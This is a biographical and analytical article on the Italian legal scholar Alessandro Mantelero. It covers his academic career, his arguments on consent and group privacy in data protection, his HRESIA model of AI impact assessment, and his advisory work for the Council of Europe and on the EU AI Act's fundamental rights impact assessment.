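# Alessandro Mantelero: career, advisory work and approach to AI impact assessment

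## Who is Alessandro Mantelero, and what posts has he held?

Alessandro Mantelero is an Italian legal scholar who works on data protection and artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at the Politecnico di Torino, Turin's technical university. He became known for his work on how an organisation can find out, before it uses an AI system, whether the system is likely to harm people's rights. He set out a method for this in his book *Beyond Data* (2022). According to his biography on the university's staff site, he has also advised the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU), the European Commission, United Nations bodies and the Brazilian Senate.

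### The legal terms

Mantelero's field starts from data protection law, the rules on how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. These rules cover a customer database, for example, or footage from a shop's camera if someone could recognise the people in it. Article 35 of the EU's main data protection statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation describes what it plans to do with the data, asks whether it needs to, works out what could go wrong for the people concerned and decides what to do about it.

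"Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for human rights protected under its own law, chiefly through the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Data protection is only one of the rights in the Charter, which also include privacy, free expression and equal treatment. An employer could handle applicants' data properly and still use software that steers women away from better-paid jobs. To catch such harms, an organisation needs a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a process for identifying and addressing the harm that an activity may do to human rights in general.

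The EU wrote a version of this exercise into the AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm builds a credit-scoring system and a bank runs it on loan applicants, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 27 requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies but also banks like this one, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA. Mantelero wrote the chapter on Article 27 in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 672-page commentary he edited with three colleagues. Politecnico di Torino's page about him lists the book among his 2026 publications.

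### Education and posts in Turin

Mantelero graduated in law from the University of Turin in 1998, with the top mark of 110 out of 110 and honours, and received a doctorate in civil law there in 2004. Civil law here means the law between private parties, covering contracts, property and liability for damage. The dates come from his *Curriculum vitae*, which is undated and has latest entries from 2019. *Alessandro Mantelero*, a biography published by the seminar organiser Salzburg Global, also lists the doctorate, though speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

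By Mantelero's account, he was a research fellow in Turin's law faculty from 1998 to 2001 and then in private law at the Politecnico until 2004. Between 2002 and 2004 he was also an assistant professor in the University of Turin's Faculty of Political Science, where he taught a course on databases and privacy, and he held another fellowship in the university's Department of Legal Studies. In 2005 the Politecnico gave him a tenured post as assistant professor of business law, and he kept a second appointment in Turin's law faculty until 2007. He moved from business law to private law at the same rank in 2012 and became associate professor in 2018.

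On his CV, Mantelero describes himself as "Full-Tenured Aggregate Professor of Private Law" from 2012 to 2017, which an English reader could mistake for a full professorship. The title translates *professore aggregato*, which Italian law gives to tenured researchers while they teach courses, and he held it alongside his assistant professorship. He has not become a full professor since. In October 2026 Politecnico di Torino still listed him as an associate professor in its Department of Management and Production Engineering.

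### A lawyer among engineers

Politecnico di Torino trains engineers and architects and has no law faculty, so lawyers there work in other departments and mostly teach students who won't practise law. Mantelero's longest-running course is introductory private law for undergraduates. He says he began teaching it in 2001, and the university lists him as in charge of such a course in every academic year from 2011/12 to 2026/27, mostly for management engineering students and at first for telecommunications engineering students too.

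His graduate teaching has changed more. From 2006 to 2010 he taught a course on the law of new technologies. From 2013/14 he taught Innovation and International Transactions Law to management engineers, and in 2020/21 Law and Technology replaced it. DIGIMED's *Teaching*, a page from an EU-funded project that he led, lists five modules for the newer course: law, technology and society; data protection; the GDPR; digital society and data governance; and AI. At doctoral level he offered Technology & Law by Design in 2016/17 and Digital Societies & Law from 2021/22. By 2024/25 the latter had become AI, Law & Digital Societies.

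The course closest to Mantelero's research is Data Ethics and Data Protection, for master's students in data science. He has taught on it since 2019/20, usually alternating each year between being in charge and collaborating. According to the Nexa Center for Internet & Society's *Digital technologies and society*, the first half covers the law on data and AI, methods of risk assessment, and the effects of data use on fundamental rights. In the second half, students study the computing side of automated decision-making. They debate case studies, using the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics as a reference, and learn the basics of designing a risk assessment for an automated decision-making system, including its effects on vulnerable groups. Antonio Vetrò and Marco Rondina are co-lecturers, and Giuseppe Vaciago, with whom Mantelero has written several papers on big data, is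 a collaborator.

His position is therefore rather different from that of a law school professor. His students will build such systems or buy them for a company, and few will argue a case about one. A list of rights is not much use to them without a procedure for checking a design against it. This setting probably contributed to his later work on assessment, though it would be too simple to attribute that work to his teaching alone.

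### The Nexa Center and visiting posts

From 2011 to 2017 Mantelero was also a faculty fellow of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Politecnico. He was its Director of Privacy from 2013 until April 2017 (the end date is from the Nexa Center's *Alessandro Mantelero*). In 2017 he became legal expert on data protection and big data at SmartData@PoliTO, another Politecnico centre. By his own account, he has coordinated a double degree in management and intellectual property law with Tongji University in Shanghai since 2013.

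His visiting posts up to 2019, with the exact months for Oxford from Politecnico di Torino and the rest from Mantelero, were these:

| Period | Host | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Berkman Center for Internet & Society, Harvard University | Visiting researcher |
| March to June 2013; April to June 2014 | Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford | Visiting fellow |
| 2013 to 2016 | School of Public Administration, Nanjing University of Information Science & Technology | Visiting researcher |
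| 2015 | Internet Interdisciplinary Institute, Universitat Oberta de Catalunya | Visiting researcher |
| 2016, 2017 and 2018 | Faculty of Law and Political Science, Universitat Oberta de Catalunya | Visiting research professor |
| 2019 | Faculty of Law, Universidad de Murcia | Visiting research professor |

His titles on these visits are less certain than the places. The university lists him as a "visiting researcher" at Oxford, and the Nexa Center described him as a visiting professor at Nanjing, in 2013 only. He kept his job in Turin throughout. His two stays at Oxford, seven months in total, mattered most for his later work because he spent them on privacy and big data. In Murcia he worked on health data, risk management and the GDPR with a grant from the region's science foundation.

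Less is documented about the years after 2019. Mantelero's biographies also mention the Center for Technology and Society at FGV Direito, a Brazilian law school, without a date, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. His press biography on Politecnico di Torino's site lists the institute among his visiting positions. In his longer biography, he describes the link more precisely as membership of a working group on data regulation in 2020 and 2021, which is the safer description.

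### Journals

Mantelero has edited journals for about as long as he has had a tenured post. He sat on the board of *Contratto e impresa/Europa*, an Italian contract and business law review, from 2006 to 2018. His main editorial role is at *Computer Law & Security Review*, an established technology law journal, whose editorial board he joined in 2017. His CV lists him as co-editor from 2019. Leiden University's *Gianclaudio Malgieri appointed as Associate Editor of Computer Law & Security Review* (2023) lists him as one of four associate editors under a director in chief, and he now uses the title of associate editor himself.

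Mantelero was an associate editor of the *European Data Protection Law Review* from 2015 to 2019 and then moved to its editorial review board. The journal's *Editorial Board* page lists him alongside regulators such as Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor. He is also on the boards of several Spanish and Italian law journals.

Five of the articles Mantelero selected for his CV appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review*, two of them in 2017 and 2018, when he was on its board. Editors often publish in the journals they edit, and this is not unusual in a field with few specialist journals, but it is relevant when assessing his publication list.

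### The Jean Monnet Chair

In his biography, Mantelero writes that the European Commission "awarded" him a Jean Monnet Chair in 2022. The chair is a teaching grant of up to €60,000, which gave him funding and a platform but did not change his rank at the Politecnico. The Commission explains that only a university can apply, and that the holder must already be a professor on its permanent staff. For three years, the holder teaches at least 90 hours a year on EU subjects and runs at least one further activity annually.

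Work under the chair ran from 2022 to 2025, although Mantelero's press biography dates the chair from 2021 to 2025. The cover of his *Plan for dissemination, awareness-raising, and exploitation* (2022) lists a start date of 28 February 2022 and a duration of 36 months, which means the project would end in late February 2025. The year 2021 most likely comes from the call for applications, since the project code includes it. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, announced the inaugural seminar for 5 April 2022 in its notice *Protecting Refugees in the Mediterranean Area* (2022), and the closing workshop was due on 24 February 2025.

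*Mare nostrum* is Latin for "our sea", and the project's full name was Digital Mare Nostrum – Mediterranean Digital Societies and Law (DIGIMED). It started from the idea that EU technology rules look uniform on paper, but local culture may affect how people apply them. Mantelero gave two reasons for testing this on the Mediterranean: the region had taken a less active part in the EU debate on digital regulation, and it had a "cultural homogeneity" that emphasised the role of communities. The second reason is a big assumption about a region that includes Spain, Tunisia, Greece and Turkey. He seems to have become more careful since. In his outline of the project's book, included in *Report on the Network of Experts on Digital Mediterranean Societies (NEDMS)* (2024), the main research question is whether the region has a distinctive approach rooted in its culture or simply shares problems that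 force its countries to cooperate.

The teaching team came from universities in Spain, Greece, Malta, Cyprus and Turkey, according to Politecnico di Torino's *Jean Monnet Chair* (2025). Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, joined the advisory committee. Mantelero also assembled a network of experts, including the heads of the Tunisian and Moroccan data protection authorities, the data protection chief of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act. Only five people, including Mantelero, were full members. The others were "affiliates", who contributed to research and teaching, or "partners", who took part in particular initiatives. Many of the partners had spoken at a DIGIMED event. The list is therefore better evidence of whom he could bring to a conference than of a standing research group.

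DIGIMED's *Events* lists fourteen events, on subjects including AI and refugees, archaeological data from the Roman Mediterranean, tourism data and smart cities. A conference in December 2022 brought together regulators from both shores of the Mediterranean to look for common ground in data protection law. In June 2024, the commander of the Maltese armed forces sat on the panel of a seminar in Malta on cybersecurity at sea. The last event was DIGIMED's *Privacy Cultures in the Mediterranean Area*. According to its programme, the morning covered AI, with talks on ethics and impact assessment by officials from the European Commission, the UN Development Programme and the Catalan data protection authority. The afternoon covered digital society in the Mediterranean, and the speakers included several contributors to the project's book.

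In his 2024 report, Mantelero wrote that Law and Technology, the data ethics course and the doctoral course would stay in the curriculum after the grant ended. All three are on the university's list for 2026/27, the doctoral course under its newer title.

The book, first planned as *A Sea of Data* and later renamed *Mediterranean Digital Societies: Law and Technology*, took longer. The programme for the closing event in February 2025 included a book launch, but his press biography still listed the volume as "2025, forthcoming". It now seems to be out. The law bookseller Wildy's gives its publication date as August 2026 and lists it as a Hart Publishing title, available as an open access text and an £85 hardback printed on demand. In October 2026 the book was not yet among the latest publications on Politecnico di Torino's page, so the bookseller is the only source for the date.

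Mantelero edited the volume, wrote two of its chapters and co-wrote a third, on tourist data, with his Turin colleague Maria Samantha Esposito. One of his own chapters is about international aid and cooperation projects in countries with weak legal protection for people's data and rights. Local technology partners often hold much of the power in these projects because they control access to the data and build the tools. In his outline for the chapter, he proposed protecting people through the project's own contracts, policies and guidelines, which can bind the partners regardless of local law.

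## How did a data protection scholar come to work on AI?

Mantelero came to AI through Big Data, the practice of collecting very large sets of data and searching them for patterns that nobody specified in advance. In the preface to *Beyond Data* (2022), he dates the start of this work to 2012. Moving from Big Data to AI was a small step for him because, as he argues in the book's first chapter, today's AI stands out more for the amount of data it uses than for any likeness to human thinking. Over those ten years, his view of what the law should protect expanded from the individual's control over data to groups of people, and then to human rights as a whole.

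### The Italian books

His first two books are about companies and the people they affect. He published *Attività di impresa in Internet e tutela della persona* ("Internet business and the protection of the person") in 2004, the year he received his doctorate. *Il costo della privacy tra valore della persona e ragione d'impresa* ("The cost of privacy between the value of the person and the interests of business") followed in 2007.

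The third book, *Il ruolo dello Stato nelle dinamiche della responsabilità civile da danni di massa* (2013), is about the state's role in civil liability when many people suffer the same kind of harm. According to the full title on Mantelero's CV, it covers three Italian cases: depleted uranium, which soldiers blamed for their cancers; blood products that infected patients; and the Vajont dam, where a landslide into the reservoir in 1963 sent a wave over the top and killed about 2,000 people.

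There is little sign that this book led to his later work, although an AI system can also harm a great many people at once. Mantelero doesn't mention the book in his preface, and *Beyond Data* is about preventing harm at the design stage and expressly leaves out liability after the event.

He names a ten-page article from 2012 in an Italian law review, on Big Data and the concentration of "digital information power", as his starting point. He was worried that a few large organisations held both the data and the ability to make predictions from it. This worry led to his two spring visits to Oxford, where he worked out what it meant for consent.

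### Why consent fails

Mantelero first presented the argument at an Oxford seminar in June 2013 and published it as *The future of consumer data protection in the E.U.* (2014). He criticized "notice and consent", the model in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree or refuse. The model relies on two older principles, that a company must state its purpose when it collects the data and that it must then keep to that purpose.

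Mantelero starts with the earliest data protection laws, which gave consent no role. In the 1950s and 1960s only governments and large corporations could afford mainframe computers, and people feared that these organisations would watch them. Legislators responded by making the owners of databases register them or obtain a licence, giving citizens a right to see how their data were used, and setting up public authorities to enforce the rules. Asking for consent would have made little sense because most collection was compulsory, personal data had little commercial value, and hardly anyone understood the machines, which Mantelero compares to "a sort of modern god, with sacral attendants".

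Consent became part of data protection with the arrival of the personal computer. From the mid-1970s, many more businesses could process data, and they began to profile customers to sell to them. Personal data now had commercial value, so people wanted a say in how it was used. Consent gave them one, and it worked tolerably well while the analysis stayed simple. A customer could understand, for example, that a shop recorded purchases to send suitable offers.

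Mantelero claims that Big Data has brought back the conditions of the mainframe age. Once again, a few organisations, the "data barons", hold most of the information and ordinary people cannot follow what happens to it. He doubts that cheaper technology will spread this power as the personal computer did, because that power depends on the databases, which competitors cannot simply buy. Publishing more data would not help much either, since only organisations with the right tools and staff can learn anything from it.

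Consent then fails for three reasons. The company often can't state its purpose, because it runs the analysis to find connections it doesn't yet know about, so the notice becomes vague. If the company writes a long and detailed notice, few people can understand it. And many people have no real choice. Someone whose friends are all on one social network can't recreate those connections elsewhere, and incompatible data formats make leaving even harder.

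Suppose a shopper accepts a loyalty card from a supermarket that says it will use purchase records to improve its service. Two years later, the supermarket combines the records with other data and finds a pattern of purchases that predicts which customers are about to run short of money. The shopper consented, but neither side could have described this use of the records at the time. In Mantelero's own example, people give data to a company under its privacy policy, and a government then obtains the data by compulsory order, although those people would probably have refused to give it to the government directly.

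Mantelero also doesn't think removing names solves the problem. Analysts can often identify people in an "anonymous" dataset, and even when they can't, they can still find patterns in a group's behaviour and treat its members worse.

His remedy is modelled on the approval of medicines, in which the manufacturer has a drug tested for side effects and a public authority decides whether to allow it, so patients don't have to test it themselves. Under his proposal, a company that planned to use Big Data analytics would first pay for an independent assessment of the effects on data protection, social surveillance and discrimination. If the data protection authority approved the result, the company could include all its users without asking for consent, provided it told them what the assessment had found and let them opt out. It would update the assessment whenever the product changed and seek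 new authorisation for significant changes. He would keep ordinary consent where people can still understand what they are agreeing to.

Mantelero himself raises an obvious objection to this, which is that people would lose the chance to bargain over their data. He replies that they mostly have no such chance now, because companies offer their terms on a "take it or leave it" basis. That seems right for large online services. His confidence in the authorities is less convincing. He says that they, unlike consumers, have the technical knowledge to judge the risks, and he cites their interventions over Google Glass and Facebook. These cases show that regulators sometimes notice a problem before users do, but not that a regulator could examine every large analytics project in Europe before it starts. Mantelero accepts that the whole system depends on the authorities' independence and would fund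 them through compulsory fees from applicants, but this would give them a financial reason to encourage applications.

The EU did not adopt this scheme. In the final GDPR, consent remains one of the legal grounds for using data, and organisations carry out their own DPIAs. They must consult the authority beforehand only if the assessment shows a high risk that they have not managed to reduce. But the 2014 article contains much of Mantelero's later approach. In both, the assessment takes place before use and covers social and ethical effects, and lawyers cannot carry it out alone.

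### From individuals to groups

Mantelero developed the point about anonymous groups in his next major article, *Personal data for decisional purposes in the age of analytics* (2016). Privacy and data protection are individual rights. They belong to the person the data describe, and that person usually has to make the complaint. Analytics, however, sorts people into categories and supports decisions about the whole category. Mantelero concluded that the law also needed a "collective dimension" of data protection to guard groups against discriminatory and invasive uses of data.

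One of his examples is the neighbourhood credit score, which rates people by where they live. A lender might charge a woman more because she lives in an area with a low score, even if she has always paid her debts. The lender may hold no wrong information about her, and the score may come entirely from anonymous figures, so a right to see or correct her own data wouldn't help her much. She and her neighbours probably don't know that they belong to the group. His other examples include price discrimination and PredPol, an American program that predicted where crimes would occur so that police could patrol there.

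Older ideas of group privacy do not fit such cases, as Helm (2016) explains in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, a literature review that discusses Mantelero's article at length. The American lawyer Edward Bloustein wrote in 1978 of a "right to huddle", meaning the privacy that individuals seek when they associate with others. That idea suits a trade union or a circle of friends, whose members know that they belong and stay together for some time. But an algorithm grouped the residents of the lender's low-scoring area, who had never associated in this way.

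Mantelero used consumer and environmental law as his legal model. If a firm puts an unfair term into a million contracts, a consumer association can challenge it on behalf of customers who have never met. He wanted similar representation for people grouped together by data analysis, and a wider risk assessment that included ethical and social concerns. One difficulty is that these people may not notice the harm. A borrower may never learn why a loan was expensive, whereas a customer can find an unfair term by reading the contract.

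Helm finds the article's survey of the problem "extremely valuable" but its theory thin. Mantelero says that a collective interest is "not the mere sum of individual interests", and Helm points out that this defines such an interest only by what it is not. A sceptic could answer that harm to a neighbourhood is just harm to each of the people in it. The objection may matter less in practice, since consumer associations manage without settling what a group is, but it does matter when members of a group disagree. Some residents may welcome the extra patrols that crime prediction brings, while others are tired of police stops, and a body that speaks for "the neighbourhood" needs some way of deciding between them.

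Mantelero joined the two arguments in *From Group Privacy to Collective Privacy*, his chapter in *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot. He proposed rules that would provide legal representation for collective interests, require an assessment of several kinds of impact, and give data protection authorities a role. He did not yet have a procedure that a company could follow.

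### PESIA and the Geneva workshop

Mantelero had the opportunity to design one through VIRT-EU, an EU-funded project on ethics in technology development. Its partners included the IT University of Copenhagen, the London School of Economics and the Politecnico. The project produced the privacy, ethical and social impact assessment, or PESIA, which added questions about ethics and society to the usual privacy assessment. The work is clearly linked to Mantelero's earlier research. The *D4.1 PESIA first report*, which the project posted online in 2020, has a section in its chapter on the limits of the DPIA about moving "from an individual to a collective dimension in data protection", which is almost word for word the subtitle of his 2016 article.

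PESIA was broader than a DPIA, but its legal part still dealt mainly with data protection. By Mantelero's account, this changed in 2018, when he presented the model in Geneva at a privacy workshop organised by the UN human rights office. Joe Cannataci, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, encouraged him to look beyond data protection to human rights more broadly. Discussions at a meeting of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights a few days later pushed him in the same direction.

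This story comes only from Mantelero's preface. Cannataci doesn't mention the workshop in his foreword to the book, but he does say there that he had argued since 2016 for seeing privacy as a right on which others depend, such as free expression and freedom of assembly, so the advice would have been consistent with his views.

It also filled a gap. A city whose software sends social workers mainly to poor families may still be handling those families' data lawfully. A lawyer could try to bring such unequal treatment under data protection by reading its principle of "fairness" very broadly, and some proposals do something like this. Mantelero thinks this stretches data protection too far and that each right should be assessed in its own terms.

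### HRESIA

The result was the human rights, ethical and social impact assessment, or HRESIA. Mantelero published a first version in 2018 in the article "AI and Big Data" in *Computer Law & Security Review*, which he called a "blueprint" in the subtitle. It is the only title that mentions AI among the selected publications on his CV, which go up to 2019. He published the full model in 2022 in *Beyond Data*, a 200-page open access book.

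HRESIA has two main parts. The first and central part is the human rights impact assessment. In the second, a committee of experts considers the system's ethical and social effects. Both should happen while developers can still change the design, and Mantelero wants the people affected to take part.

He separates human rights from social and ethical values because they draw on different standards. Human rights have a basis in law, and treaties and court decisions give an assessor in Turin and one in Madrid much the same starting point. Social and ethical values are often unwritten and vary more between communities. For example, if a robot helps to look after elderly people, their right to privacy limits what its cameras may record in either city. But whether it is acceptable for a machine to take over care that families are used to giving may well depend on the place.

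This is also why Mantelero distrusts general ethics guidelines. He warns that a code can "transplant" ethical values from one setting into another where they may not belong. As early as 2014, he cited the privacy researcher David Wright's argument that prescriptive ethical guidance is problematic because so much depends on context. PESIA had used a questionnaire for its ethical part, but in HRESIA he replaced this with the committee, whose members can discuss the particular system and the place where it will operate.

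He took the idea from medicine and research, where hospitals and universities have long used ethics committees, and also looked at committees that companies had set up. The medical comparison is only partly helpful. In the EU, a clinical trial cannot go ahead if the ethics committee refuses it, but a committee that a company sets up for its own AI products has only the powers the company gives it, unless a law gives it more.

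The line between the parts also cannot be completely sharp. Mantelero agrees with legal scholars who say that social and political influences affect how courts apply human rights, even when the judgments do not acknowledge them. Keeping the parts separate is still useful in practice, because a company whose system discriminates against women cannot then offset this with a good score for its social benefits.

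### The foreword and the reviews

Cannataci writes in his foreword that the book could equally have been called *Beyond Law*, because Mantelero, a lawyer, argues that law is not enough. Cannataci welcomes the extension to all human rights, and he thinks HRESIA "promises to be a better start than most". But he says a book of this length cannot prove the method useful for every kind of AI, and he challenges other scholars, and possibly Mantelero, to try it on a long list of hard cases.

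His main example is the autonomous weapon, such as a cheap drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them. He also asks how HRESIA could help when AI makes workers redundant, and whether it would help a government decide to support, regulate or ban care robots. He takes another question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a household robot told to feed the children. The robot finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat, because nobody has told it what the cat means to the family.

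HRESIA seems to suit some of these questions better than others. The care robot is close to an ideal case because clear rights are at stake and values differ from place to place. Job losses are harder, because they come from thousands of separate decisions by employers, and an assessment of one product may find little wrong with it. A good committee might well ask what happens when the fridge is empty in the case of Russell's robot, but the engineers would still have to find a way to make the robot understand the answer. Mantelero's two worked cases, on consumer devices and a smart city, are less extreme than Cannataci's, and both apply the human rights part of the model.

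Published reactions have been favourable, though the best-known ones come from the publisher's page for *Beyond Data*, where one would expect praise. Charles Raab, reviewing the book for the *International Review of Law, Computers & Technology*, calls it a "thoughtful and constructive contribution" and notes that Mantelero draws on practical experience of policy as well as academic work. In a review posted on LinkedIn, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a well-known writer on Big Data, describes HRESIA as a "powerful framework" that organisations can put into practice. He had an earlier connection to Mantelero, who thanked him in 2014 for "inspiring conversations" at Oxford.

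## What has he done for the Council of Europe, the EU and governments?

In the preface to *Beyond Data*, Mantelero recalls that he became an adviser as a result of several comments he left online on a draft report about Big Data. Antoinette Rouvroy, a researcher at the University of Namur in Belgium, was writing the report for the Council of Europe. The revised version, *Of Data and Men*, is dated 11 January 2016, and Salzburg Global gives the same year for Mantelero's appointment.

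Until 2022 he advised the Consultative Committee of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The states that have joined the treaty are bound by it and sit on the committee, which publishes non-binding guidance on how to apply the treaty. An adviser can therefore contribute many of his own ideas to a text that dozens of governments adopt, but companies will not be fined for ignoring the guidance.

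### The Big Data guidelines

His first text for the committee, on Big Data, was the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals with regard to the processing of personal data* (2017). Unusually, a footnote credits Mantelero with preparing the initial draft and the later versions, though the text is the committee's. Of the 50 voting members consulted in writing, Germany and Ireland objected, and Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained, for reasons the footnote doesn't give.

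The guidelines start from the weakness of consent, which he had worked on at Oxford. Under them, the organisation using the data should assess the risks. It should consider legal, social and ethical effects, including effects on groups, and use people qualified to judge each kind of effect. It should review the assessment regularly and publish the results, but it can put confidential material in a separate annex that only the data protection authority may read.

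Some of the recommendations are practical. Where possible, an organisation should test a system for bias on a small amount of data before using it more widely. If the organisation infers something sensitive from ordinary data, such as an illness from a shopping list, it should protect the result as it would a medical record. When there are signs of discrimination, the organisation should show that there was none. Staff with reasonable arguments against the system's recommendation should be free not to follow it.

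The guidelines are milder than the system of prior approval that Mantelero proposed in 2014. They keep consent, and they require the company to consult the authority only if the effects may be significant. But the company has to tell people what the assessment found, perhaps through an interface that simulates what the use of their data could mean for them. If it has clear power over them, as an employer does, it also has to show that this power did not affect their decision. It is hard to tell whether Mantelero had changed his mind or was writing what 50 members might accept.

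Under the guidelines, if an assessment shows a high impact on ethical values, the organisation can also set up an independent ethics committee to identify which values are at stake. This is an early version of the expert committee in HRESIA, his later assessment model.

### The report and guidelines on AI

The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019) is a booklet containing a report and a set of guidelines. The report is signed by Mantelero and carries a notice that the opinions are his own and not necessarily official policy. An earlier printing, Mantelero's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2018), dates from October of that year. The Convention 108 committee adopted the guidelines on 25 January 2019. Like the Big Data guidelines, they are not binding.

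According to a footnote in the guidelines, they build on the report. Politecnico di Torino's biography of Mantelero credits him with drafting the guidelines, which is plausible, but the printed version names no drafter.

In the report, Mantelero leaves aside human-like AI and concentrates on systems already in use or close to it. One of his better arguments is about bias. Defenders of a biased system often point out that people are biased too, and he gives four reasons why this comparison fails:

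- A badly designed system repeats its mistake for everyone in the same position, while a human error affects one case.
- AI made more errors than people in most complicated decisions.
- Society is readier to excuse a human mistake than a machine's.
- A count of the victims leaves out who they are and how badly they suffer. Self-driving cars might kill fewer people overall, for example, but more cyclists.

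The claim about error rates describes the systems of 2018 and has aged badly. The rest of the argument does not depend on it.

He is also sceptical about two popular remedies. Publishing how an algorithm works helps less than one might expect, because developers keep changing it and few people have the time or skill to check it. Leaving the final decision to a human may not help much either, because an official may trust a result that looks mathematical or fear punishment for overruling it. Mantelero therefore asks whether the official is free to disagree. If not, he wants the people affected to discuss whether to use the system at all. He calls the choice not to use AI the "zero option" and thinks consumers should have it too, through a right to a "non-smart" version of a device.

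The guidelines are shorter and more cautious. They replace the consumer's right with encouragement for companies to offer "feasible alternatives" to AI. Other recommendations, such as a right to object to technologies that influence people's opinions and personal development, go further than the Big Data guidelines.

The most useful recommendation may be on public procurement. A public body buying an AI system should require the supplier to assess the effects on human rights beforehand and to watch for harm afterwards ("algorithm vigilance" in the guidelines). The term resembles "pharmacovigilance", the monitoring of medicines after their approval, and Mantelero had used medicines as his model in 2014. A city can put this duty into a contract without waiting for a new law, and the contract then binds the supplier even though the guidelines do not.

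### The study for an AI treaty

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's governments set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Mantelero worked for CAHAI as a scientific expert and, according to his biography, also represented the Convention 108 committee there.

His main contribution was a signed study, *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments* (2020), which again carries a notice that the views are not necessarily those of the institution. He reviewed existing instruments on data protection, health, democracy and justice, and worked out what the principles states had already accepted in binding treaties should mean for AI. He used the same approach in his book chapter on data protection and healthcare, *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework* (2020). The approach is attractive because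 governments find it hard to reject principles they have already accepted.

He presented the results by videoconference in July 2020, and the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) summarises his proposals. He considered existing treaties a suitable common basis but recommended a new binding instrument specifically on AI, with general principles and some detailed provisions. Non-binding instruments for particular sectors would supplement it, since governments can revise these more easily as the technology changes. Participants also discussed strengthening existing treaties through additional protocols.

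CAHAI took note of the study and asked its drafting group to consider it, together with one on human rights by Catelijne Muller and one on ethics guidelines by Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. In the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* of October 2020, the group supported his conclusion that existing treaties are not tailored to AI and so do not always protect people adequately. CAHAI kept this support in the final version, which calls him "an independent consultant" and names him only in a footnote that gives the wrong Turin university. CAHAI's support is still the best evidence that an international body used his advice in reaching its own position.

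The later steps are harder to attribute to him. In its December 2021 recommendations (Council of Europe, 2021), CAHAI called for a binding general instrument and said that further instruments might be needed for particular sectors. This is close to what he had proposed, except that the sectoral instruments could be binding too. But a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had also proposed a binding instrument, possibly a convention, in September 2020. Convention 108 already worked in a similar way, with a general treaty and separate guidance for fields such as policing.

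The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024. The EU and nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel, signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. On its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, the Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field, although it binds only those that ratify it.

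The binding AI instrument that Mantelero recommended in 2020 now exists, but it lacks most of the detailed provisions he wanted. The convention consists largely of principles, and it requires states to provide for the assessment of risks and impacts without prescribing a method. States must apply it to their public authorities, but for private companies they can either apply its rules or take other measures. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this scope to the treaty's origin in negotiations between states at the Council of Europe. The scope was controversial before the treaty was adopted. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor raised concerns about the draft's scope, its clarity and its lack of clear prohibitions, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty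 on artificial intelligence* (2024).

### The campaign for the FRIA

Mantelero was also pressing for a binding duty in EU law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It relied mainly on providers to check before sale that their high-risk systems met the Act's requirements. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero called this a "conformity-oriented approach" and compared it unfavourably with a proper impact assessment.

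The difference matters because the provider often does not know enough about how customers will use the system. A firm that sells fraud-detection software can test how often the software makes mistakes. But the firm may not know that one city will use it to check housing benefit in a district with many recent immigrants, or how long a family there will go without money after a false alarm. The city can find this out more easily than the firm can.

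In June 2023, the European Parliament added a FRIA to its version of the Act, which would have required nearly every deployer of a high-risk system to carry one out. Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms would also have had to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people affected, and give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have had to give up using the system.

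Much of this disappeared in the negotiations with the member states' governments, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The final Article 27 covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain uses in banking and insurance. It no longer requires deployers to give up a system whose risks they cannot reduce. Involving affected people is now only a suggestion in a recital, one of the non-binding explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

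Mantelero's part in this is known mainly from his own account. As lead author of a 2024 report on the Jean Monnet Chair, he writes that the Center for AI and Digital Policy Europe gave him its AI Policy Leader in Academia award. He says the award was for promoting the FRIA through "active engagement" with the team of Parliament's rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through the chamber. According to the report, the rapporteur was Brando Benifei, who also belonged to the chair's network of experts. Mantelero received the award at a Brussels data protection conference on 21 May 2024, which happened to be the day the governments gave the Act their final approval.

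He quite plausibly helped, since he had a worked-out method when Parliament needed one and had access to the people writing the amendments. But in his report he does not identify any wording as his own, and he was one of many people asking for a FRIA duty, which EDRi and more than a hundred other civil society groups had called for in November 2021.

The award is not entirely independent evidence either. Mantelero's university biography lists him as an affiliate of the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, and the director of its European branch, Karine Caunes, was a partner in his network. These people had followed the Act closely enough to judge his contribution well, but they were also colleagues who shared his aims.

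In 2023 the European Commission's research department asked him to draft guidance on using the FRIA in the ethics review of AI projects. He had already sat on ethics committees for the agency that runs the European Research Council's grants, and he says this experience helped to shape HRESIA.

### Governments and other bodies

The governments of Italy (in 2018) and the Dominican Republic (in 2019–20) appointed Mantelero to committees that drafted new data protection laws. The Italian committee's task was probably to bring national law into line with the GDPR, which took effect that year. His biography does not specify which provisions he worked on.

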